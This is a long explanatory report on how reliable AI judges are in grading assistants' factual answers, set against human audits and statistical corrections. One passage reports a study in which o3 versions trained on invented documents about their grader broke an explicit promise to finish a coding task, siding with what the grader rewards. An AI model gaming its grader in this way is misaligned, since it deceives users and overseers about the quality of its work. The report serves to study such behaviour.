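In other recent tests, judges also erred mostly toward leniency. *OSReward* (2026) covers judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrongly accepted results outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five judges with subject experts, and four were more generous than the experts. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was off by about ten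 points on a typical answer, but its errors in both directions mostly canceled out, so its average score was only about one point lower than the experts'.

The fire-safety judge erred the other way, as did the one that Feng and colleagues tested with a narrow list of references. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a judge with a short reference can easily spot mismatches, including harmless ones. Without a reference, it has to find the mistake in text that looks reasonable, and it passes the answer if it finds nothing.

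Giving judges detailed instructions is the cheapest way to reduce their errors. Adding judges helps only with a suitable voting rule. If each of 14 judges independently has a 25% chance of catching a wrong answer, a majority will catch it only about 1% of the time. Rejecting an answer when at least four judges object would catch 48% of wrong answers. If each judge also independently objects to 4% of valid answers, this rule would reject only about 0.2% of them.

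In AICET's experiment, majority voting reduced the largest error in any model's estimated score from 17.6 points to 14.8, and the four-judge rule reduced it to 2.8. The researchers chose four to suit their data, so another task would need its own threshold. Using human grades to correct for each judge's error rates reduced the largest error further, to 1.2 points.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

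A judge may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates these explanations by using questions whose answers can be verified. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were more often correct. But judges also sometimes preferred their own wrong answer to another model's right one, particularly on questions they were bad at answering.

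Even this may not be favoritism, since a judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of being better than the right ones. The chance it gave other models' wrong answers was only 6.5 points lower, and that difference is the part due to self-preference.

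Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control. On average, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. But some of the effect was real, since Gemma 2 9B still favored its own worse answers by 23 points on a set of open-ended requests.

Judges may also favor models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four, though no judge saw its own answers. Checking whether a judge scores its own family's answers above the rest doesn't separate bias from answer quality. By this method, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

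Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges scored the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the others gave them 42.1%. Both gaps are 7.6 percentage points, and the average across the four model families was 6.7. Controlling for which answers people preferred didn't reduce the effect.

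The bias may come partly from familiarity. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the measured bias shrank by 61%, although they don't claim this proves the cause.

The way researchers measure self-preference can change which judges appear biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge it tested on medical answers ranked its own answers too high. OpenAI's Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers, yet gave them lower scores than the other judges did. This could happen if Terra generally scores answers harshly, but its own slightly less so.

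In these studies, judges mostly decide which answer is better, which leaves room for taste. Judges show less sign of self-preference when they compare a short answer with a reference. Chauhan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people equally well on its own answers and on GPT-4o's. In the fire-safety study, GPT-4o graded its own answers more strictly than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been too lenient in grading answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the judge may be lenient regardless of which model wrote the answer.

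A tester can avoid most of the problem by choosing a judge from a developer whose assistants aren't in the test. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for judging, but warns that some bias may remain because different companies train on much of the same text. A tester can also use a balanced panel of judges. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 18.5% of the results changed when the panel was not drawn equally from the four families.

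### Mistakes that the judge and the assistant share

A judge from another company doesn't help if it has learned the same falsehoods as the assistant. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a judge without references marks 6 of the wrong answers correct because it has learned the same falsehoods. If the judge makes no other mistakes, it will report 96% accuracy instead of 90%. This problem may be growing, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

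Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can improve accuracy. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only 91% of the time under a standard statistical model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the same model to explain why its panels did no better than a single judge.

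Panels are better at canceling out biases that differ between models, because one model's tendency to rate too high can offset another's tendency to rate too low. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the tone and toxicity of sentences, averaging the ratings of three different models brought them 35–37% closer to human ratings.

A judge needs information from outside the models to catch a false belief that they all share. A reference solution made a large difference when Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on math in 2023, and more recent judges can search the web. *AgentJudgeBench* reports that a detailed rubric improved agreement by up to 6.5 points, though not for every combination of judge and assistant.

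Having the judge reason for longer is a less dependable remedy. Extra reasoning made no difference to accuracy or leniency in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, and *AgentJudgeBench* reports a negligible effect from step-by-step reasoning. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this after controlling for uncertainty.

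### Length and confident tone

Early judges often preferred longer answers, as in the padding experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Later judges seem to do this less. In a test that added the same harmless padding to answers, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is consistent with the padding result, because they measured ordinary differences in length in answers that nobody had padded to sway the judge. They used a single set of instructions and caution that other instructions or tasks could bring the bias back.

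A preference for length is sometimes justified. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues ranked report-writing systems purely by the length of their reports. This ranking scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 means the same order as the human ranking and 0 means no relation to it, while a random order scored −0.14. Longer reports probably cover more of what people want to know, but extra length has no such advantage when the question asks for a date.

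There is less evidence on confident tone, and most of it is indirect. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which judges were more likely to accept an answer that came with reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was true. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fake references and elaborate formatting sway judges. These features also sway people, so a human audit may not expose this bias.

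A tester can measure how much a confident tone affects the judge by writing a hesitant and a confident version of several wrong answers and comparing how many of each the judge passes. For short answers, a program can also extract the name or date and show the judge only that, which removes most of the cues. That second method won't work when the tester also wants to grade confidence, because the judge then needs to see the wording.

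Training a model against the judge can magnify such biases, making its verdicts more favorable without making the answers more accurate. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that models can learn to side with their grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse.

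The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the grader rewards came to affect the model's behavior much more during training. This experiment tested honesty in coding, and the effect on factual answers could be smaller or larger. A developer can reduce the risk by testing with a different judge from the one used in training, though the new judge may share some of its weaknesses.

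### Anchoring on a supplied label

Judges can also rely too heavily on a label that comes with the material. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, one entry might be for the film *The Fast and the Furious* and the other for the whole series. The judge saw both entries and the system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified the decision.

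When the researchers reversed the decision and changed nothing else, the score moved by more than two points in 53–99% of cases. A good judge should change its score when a right decision becomes a wrong one, so this alone doesn't show bias. More worryingly, the scores often failed to separate right decisions from wrong ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, and a figure below 0.5 means wrong decisions tended to get higher scores than right ones. Detailed instructions to reason from the evidence didn't fix this.

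The same models did much better when Ravideshik and Kejriwal hid the decision and asked them whether the entries matched. Their AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00 on one system's entries with distinctive names. But this changed the task as well as hiding the label, so it doesn't prove that the label caused the failures. The judges also agreed fairly well with people on a separate sample of 102 pairs, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.87.

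In a factual test, the tester can hide the assistant's name and any earlier verdict from the judge, but not the reference answer, which the judge is supposed to follow. *AgentJudgeBench* reports that supplying the correct solution slightly reduced the accuracy of two strong judges, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper suggests that the judges compared the work too literally with the solution, much as GPT-4o did with the fire agency's brief replies.

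The reference still helps most judges far more than it harms them. The tester can limit the harm by listing acceptable variations beside the reference, or by giving the judge independent evidence, as FactForm does. The judge could also flag any reply that contradicts the reference but seems well supported, so that a person can check which is wrong.

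## How do judged scores compare with human audits?

People can test a judge directly by grading the same answers it graded. They can also audit the assistants separately, with their own questions and their own rules about what counts as a fault. Because the questions and rules differ, a separate audit may find a much higher failure rate than the judge did even if the judge made no mistakes.

### The same claims, graded twice

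OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its web-searching grader for GPT-5 had extracted from answers to typical ChatGPT questions. The people agreed with the grader on about 75% of the claims. Manual inspection of the disagreements showed that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

On its own, 75% agreement is weak evidence, because most claims are true. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims and 50 are false. A grader that was right 75% of the time would make 250 mistakes. At most 50 of those could be false claims marked true, so at least 200 would be true claims marked false. The grader would report an error rate between 20% and 30%, when the real rate is 5%.

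The 75% figure is also hard to reconcile with the grader finding errors in only 12.7% of o3's claims. If people had rejected no more claims than that, they and the grader could have disagreed on 25% only if they almost never rejected the same ones. So the claims that people checked probably included more doubtful ones than usual, or the comparison used more than two verdicts. Including extra doubtful claims is a sensible way to look for a grader's mistakes, but the 75% then doesn't carry over to ordinary answers.

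The grader's accuracy depends on who was right when it disagreed with people. If every disagreement was an error that people had missed, the grader could be perfect. OpenAI's inspection suggests that many were, but OpenAI gives no count. Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal errors that both people and the grader missed.

This evidence supports comparisons between models better than it supports any single error rate. Suppose a grader catches 75% of false claims and wrongly rejects 3% of true ones. If 12% of an old model's claims and 3% of a new model's claims are false, the grader will report error rates of 11.6% and 5.2%. The real error rate fell by 75%, but the reported rate fell by only 56%. As long as the grader has the same error rates for both models, its mistakes make the improvement look smaller than it is. This is reassuring about the 65% drop that OpenAI reported between o3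 and gpt-5-thinking. But a newer model's errors may be harder to spot, in which case the grader would miss more of them and the improvement would look too large.

SAFE's developers ran a similar comparison in 2024. SAFE, the grader that checks claims with Google Search, agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The developers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If those 100 were typical, SAFE was wrong and the crowd workers were right on at most 7% of all the claims.

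The comparison favored SAFE, though. The human verdicts came from FActScore and relied on Wikipedia alone, so a true claim that Wikipedia leaves out would count as a human mistake. OpenAI and SAFE's developers also had a stake in the result, since each was deciding whether its own grader was better than people.

### Errors that people miss

Outside researchers have also found that people miss errors that models catch. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful to a source document. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that people approve a summary if most of it is right.

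Five open models graded the summaries sentence by sentence, and the sentence grades were combined in two ways. If one sentence in three is unsupported, a strict rule gives the summary 0 and an average gives it 0.67. The average matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five models in the other two.

The researchers also looked for summaries that people had approved but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. These made up 2% to 40% of the approved summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator checked a sample of 78 of these sentences against the source documents and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The models were too strict about some of the rest, and others were unclear.

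This doesn't show that the models are better graders overall. Zhang and colleagues looked for errors that people had missed but did not do the same for the models, which had sentence-level error rates of roughly 10% to 29%. The people had also given each summary a single label, which made it easy to overlook one bad sentence. They might have done better grading each sentence separately.

Errors that human auditors miss can make an accurate AI judge look worse than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 answers contain an error and the auditors catch 30 of them. A perfect judge would reject all 40, so it would agree with the auditors on 90 answers and appear to wrongly reject 10 of the 70 they approved. A less accurate judge that missed the same 10 errors as the auditors, and no others, would agree with them on all 100.

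People also disagree about the standard on questions that call for judgment. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginner-level law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average, so no judge could closely match all the graders. Only 42% of grades were within one point of the answer's mean.

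Nagl and colleagues asked whether their AI judge disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other. They had three people independently grade each of 45 solutions to legal problems, using the same rubric as the judge. The judge's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the human grades and a kappa of 0.60. The researchers also tried five other judges. On solutions written by people, two judges from different companies passed a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a single human reviewer.

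A date or a name leaves less room for opinion than a legal argument. Long answers about politics or health combine plain facts with choices about emphasis, so people may agree on the facts but disagree about whether the answer is misleading. If a tester records only one overall grade, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is about the facts or the emphasis.

A tester can make human grades more reliable by having two people grade each claim without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. A third person can then settle any disagreements by looking at the evidence. This takes longer, so the tester can check fewer answers.

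### Audits of assistants in use

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led one of the largest audits of how assistants handle news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025.

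The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organizers didn't select them for difficulty. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and the broadcasters lifted any technical blocks that would have stopped the assistants from reading it.

In total, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They looked for inaccuracies, sourcing problems, missing context, opinion presented as fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. For each, they recorded no issues, some issues, or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

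The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor issue in 81%. The most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of that gap came from sourcing, where 72% of Gemini's answers had significant issues.

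These figures could be too low or too high. Project teams at each broadcaster rechecked every issue a journalist had marked as significant, which would remove false alarms but not find errors the journalist had missed. But the broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because they worry about losing readers to AI assistants. The EBU gave the journalists detailed definitions and examples, but people in 22 organizations may still have drawn the line between "some" and "significant" in different places.

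When it announced the results, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. The BBC had carried out an earlier audit by itself. On comparable measures, the share of answers in its sample with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds.

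An audit that asks each question once can't show how much the answers vary. To measure this, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is asking several chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers 22 questions asked over ten weeks. The questions range from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff graded the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratic questions.

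The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes gave out-of-date figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. As the report's title suggests, an answer could be wrong one day and right the next.

Asking the same questions every day makes such changes much easier to find. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in seven, an audit that asks once has an 86% chance of missing the problem, while asking daily for ten weeks would produce about ten wrong answers. But 22 questions asked on 70 days produce 1,540 answers about only 22 subjects. A chatbot that always gets one of the questions wrong has an error rate of at least 4.5%, and replacing that question could lower the rate by 4.5 percentage points. This design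 is therefore better for measuring stability than for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in general.

Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of subjects in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. They tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics from 15 countries, such as India's caste system and Romania's health service. One group of experts wrote or checked a reference paragraph on each topic. Another group asked the chatbots for short descriptions, in English and local languages, and scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 for factuality, neutrality, balance and tone.

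Average factuality scores ranged from 3.75 to 4.38 by country. These averages can't be turned into a failure rate, because an average of 4 could mean that every answer was good but slightly imprecise, or that three-quarters of the answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1.

The experts' comments are more informative. For example, the chatbots accurately described how Romania funds and staffs its hospitals but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that have damaged public trust. A judge that checked only the claims in the answers would find little wrong. Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have scored some answers differently, particularly for neutrality and balance.

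### What "expert-judged" means in NewsBench

Some audits that sound as if humans did the grading rely on AI judges. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as "expert-judged". The company recruited former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts to define a good answer. It then adjusted AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used them to grade more answers than the experts could have.

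NewsBench is therefore an AI-judged test with human validation. People set the standard and supplied the verdicts used to tune the judges, but the published scores depend on the AI judges. Tuning can make a judge look better than it is, because the judge may match the experts' existing verdicts more closely than it would match their verdicts on new answers. The 86% is stronger evidence if it comes from answers the company didn't use for tuning.

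The judges found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers. If experts disagreed with 14% of the judges' verdicts on all the answers, the experts' error rate could be anywhere from 16% to 44%. The range is probably narrower, since some of the disagreements would cancel out.

The same calculation shows which differences between chatbots are large enough to trust. The judges found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. If the judges disagree with experts on 14% of each chatbot's answers, ChatGPT's error rate could be as high as 23%, Gemini's as low as 11% and Claude's as low as 27%. ChatGPT would still have a lower error rate than Claude, but it might not have a lower one than Gemini.

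Forum AI gives more prominence to a much larger figure, the 90% of answers about the US midterm elections that were materially flawed. That figure counts partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media as well as factual errors. About one in three answers on voting-related topics contained a factual error, so anyone who reads the 90% as an error rate will think the chatbots are wrong almost three times as often as the judges found.

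### Why audits often report more failures

A developer may report that a few percent of an assistant's claims are false, while an audit finds fault with nearly half of its answers. Both can be right. Part of the gap comes from counting answers instead of claims. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is:

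1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With a 2% error rate and ten claims, this is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Longer answers fare worse:

| Share of claims that are false | Answers with an error: 5 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |

The calculation can also estimate the error rate per claim from the error rate per answer. The EBU's journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. If each answer had contained ten independent claims, a claim error rate of only 2.2% would have produced that result.

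However, errors in real answers aren't independent. An assistant that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong. If 100 answers make ten claims each and 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, anywhere from two to 20 answers could contain errors, depending on how the false claims are distributed. A tester who wants to know how many answers contain errors should count those answers directly instead of relying on the formula.

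The fault rate also depends on what counts as a fault. The EBU's 45% would be 81% if it included minor issues. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products about that year's US elections. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, but only 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The smaller figure would matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant for voting information.

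Partly correct answers raise the same difficulty. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that 78% of ChatGPT-4o's answers about the UK's 2024 general election were correct. The other 22% were either false or only partly correct, so fewer than 22% were plainly false. The institute warns that different ways of assessing accuracy give different results.

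Audits also count faults that a factual judge doesn't score. In the EBU's audit, 45% of answers had a significant issue, and 20% had a significant accuracy problem. The other 25% of answers, more than half of the failures, failed only because of sourcing, missing context or the treatment of opinion.

An answer can be correct and still be faulted for its source. Forum AI reports that Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has. A serious sourcing fault occurred when Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence, altered a quotation from it, and linked to an unrelated newspaper's video. A judge that checked only whether a similar remark had been broadcast might have passed the claim, but the journalist objected that listeners would mistake a joke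 for Radio France's reporting.

Whether to count such faults depends on what the tester wants to know. Readers need accurate sources to check an answer, and a broadcaster has good reason to care when an assistant misrepresents its work. But neither fault belongs in an estimate of how often an assistant states something false, so an audit is more useful for comparison if it reports factual errors separately, as the EBU's does.

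The subject of the questions can make as much difference as the grading rules. Excluding sourcing issues, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll changed as the news developed, so an assistant could repeat a figure that had been correct a few days earlier. Because the EBU had to choose its questions well in advance, it probably left out some fast-moving stories that would have produced more errors.

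Full Fact saw more serious failures when it chose harder material. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in which AI models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. In the later daily test, none of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind the test's sensitive questions. The chatbots may have improved, but the tasks were also different.

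Judged tests can be harder than audits. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, which OpenAI had filtered for difficulty. That is twice the share of answers with significant accuracy problems in the EBU's audit, where the assistants could search the web and many of the questions were easier.

Which version of a product is tested can widen or narrow the gap. Developers usually announce results for their newest models, while the EBU and Dragomir and colleagues tested the free versions. Audits also take months. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the EBU collected its answers in the spring, but had moved to GPT-5 by the time the report appeared in October. The results fairly described what people had been using in the spring, but were already out of date for ChatGPT.

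These differences help explain why audits don't agree on which assistant is best. Gemini came last of four assistants in the EBU's audit, mainly because of its sourcing, but had the second-highest overall score of eight in the study by Dragomir and colleagues, which didn't score sourcing separately. Grok had the highest overall score in that study but the most answers with errors in NewsBench. The election study and NewsBench both found ChatGPT more accurate than Claude, and because they used different questions, their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than either result alone. But both concentrated on news and politics in the same year, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

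A tester can find out how much of a gap between judged and audited scores comes from the judge by having it grade the audit's answers under the audit's rules. The judge would also need to use the facts as they stood on the day the assistant answered, as the EBU told its journalists to do. A judge searching the web months later might mark an accurate death toll as wrong because the number had since risen.

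## Can a small human sample correct the judge?

If people grade a random sample of the answers that the judge graded, a tester can measure how far off the judge's score is and correct it. The corrected score is less precise than the raw one appears to be, because it depends on a few hundred human grades as well as thousands of automatic ones.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

The lenient judge in the calibration example passes 96% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones (a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.70), so an assistant that gets 60% right scores 69.6%, and one that gets 70% right scores 76.2%. Both scores are too high, and the ten-point gap between the assistants shrinks to 6.6 points because the judge wrongly passes more of the weaker assistant's answers.

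A judge without reference answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose it grades 100 yes-or-no questions by its own answers, 80 of which are right. Assistants A and B also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. The judge marks those right answers wrong and the wrong ones right, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%, although B is ten points more accurate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that grading two-option questions this way always reverses the ranking when every assistant correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

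A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work back to the true accuracy. If *a* is the true accuracy and *p* is the share of answers the judge passes, then:

*p* = *a* × sensitivity + (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *a* gives:

*a* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first assistant, this is (0.696 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.396/0.66, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

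Dividing by 0.66 restores the ten-point gap but magnifies any error in the inputs by about half. If sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers almost equally often, and a tiny error in the inputs can move the result by tens of points.

The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from human grades, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that covers chance variation in both the judged answers and the human sample. Suppose the judge grades 5,000 answers, and both people and the judge grade another 250, of which 150 are right and 100 wrong. The corrected estimate is 60%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3.3 points. The 250 human grades alone would also give 60%, but with a standard error of 3.1 points, so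 using the judge makes the estimate slightly less precise in this example.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human grading alone, assuming unlimited judged answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for an assistant that is right half the time, and above about 93% for one that is right 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, but even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

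### Adding the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same data. It doesn't need the judge's error rates, only the average gap between human and automatic grades:

estimate = judge's average over the 5,000 answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) over the 250

In the example, people pass 150 of the 250 audited answers. The judge passes 144 of the 150 right answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 174. The average difference between the human and judge scores is (150 − 174)/250, or −9.6 points. Adding this to the judge's pass rate of 69.6% gives an estimate of 60.0%.

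The judge's grades also help correct for a human sample that is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the sample contains 160 right answers instead of 150. The human grades alone would give 64%, which is four points too high. But the judge would also pass about 181 of these answers, or 72.4%, compared with 69.6% of the 5,000, which indicates that the sample was unusually good. The average difference is now −8.4 points, so the estimate is 61.2%.

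Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact variance. For *n* judged and *m* audited answers, it is:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + [(1 − *a*)(1 − specificity) + *a*(1 − sensitivity) − (*a* − *p*)²]/*m*

With the numbers above, this is 0.00004 + 0.00054, for a standard error of 2.4 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the audit, so grading another 50,000 answers automatically would barely reduce it.

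A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its grades are noisy. It starts from the human average and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the 5,000 answers and its average on the 250. The best fraction here is 0.71.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Human grades needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 69.6% | 0.7 points | None would repeat its 9.6-point bias |
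| 250 human grades alone | 60.0% | 3.1 points | 250 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 60.0% | 3.3 points | 222 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60.0% | 2.4 points | 413 |
| PPI++ | 60.0% | 2.3 points | 472 |

The judge therefore adds about as much information as 160 more human grades, or 220 with tuning. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate always has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate, provided the audited answers are a random sample of the answers under test.

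### How much human work can a judge save?

How much the judge reduces the need for human grades depends on *r*, the correlation between its grades and the human ones. Even with unlimited judged answers, the judge can multiply the effective number of human grades by at most 1/(1 − *r*²). In the example, *r*² is 0.49, so the limit is 1.98. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it uses only the grades and a random sample.

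The paper's main result is that *r*² can't exceed one-half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the assistant's answers. In that case, the judge can at best halve the human work, however many answers it grades. This condition is most likely to hold for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

The limit still applies when a judge has high agreement with people. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. A judge that passes every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it saves no human work. If a judge makes the same number of mistakes, half on right answers and half on wrong ones, each human grade is worth 1.25 grades without the judge. If it instead catches every wrong answer and its only mistakes are failing right ones, each human grade is still worth only 1.8.

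Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. The savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the savings increased when the judge gave a probability instead of a pass or fail, but they stayed below a factor of two when the judge graded a stronger model.

The limit matters much less when grading is easier than answering, as it is for short questions with a reference answer. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 98%, and the assistant were right 60% of the time, each human grade combined with the judge's grades would be as informative as about 12 human grades alone. The example judge is right more often than the assistant it grades (86% against 60%), so the theorem doesn't apply. Its gain is still just under a factor of two because it marks so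 many wrong answers as correct.

People and the judge can compare two assistants by grading their replies to the same questions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human grading saved is then roughly the squared correlation between the difference in the two replies' human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. On six sets of machine translations, comparisons were generally more precise when both systems received the same inputs than when they received separate ones.

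### Reusing one audit for several assistants

A product that changes every few weeks would need a new audit each time, so testers have good reason to reuse an old one. Suppose the example assistant's accuracy improves from 60% to 70%, which raises its judged score to 76.2%. Subtracting the 9.6-point difference found in the old audit gives 66.6%, which is too low, because the better assistant produces fewer wrong answers for the judge to pass. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives exactly 70%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it despite its higher variance.

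But the formula is right only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose two assistants are both right 60% of the time, and the judge passes 30% of the first one's wrong answers but 40% of the second's, perhaps because the second's wrong answers are more plausible. The second assistant's judged score is then four points higher. If the tester corrects both scores with the first assistant's error rates, the false lead grows to six points.

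*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did considerably better with Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
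|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared audit | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
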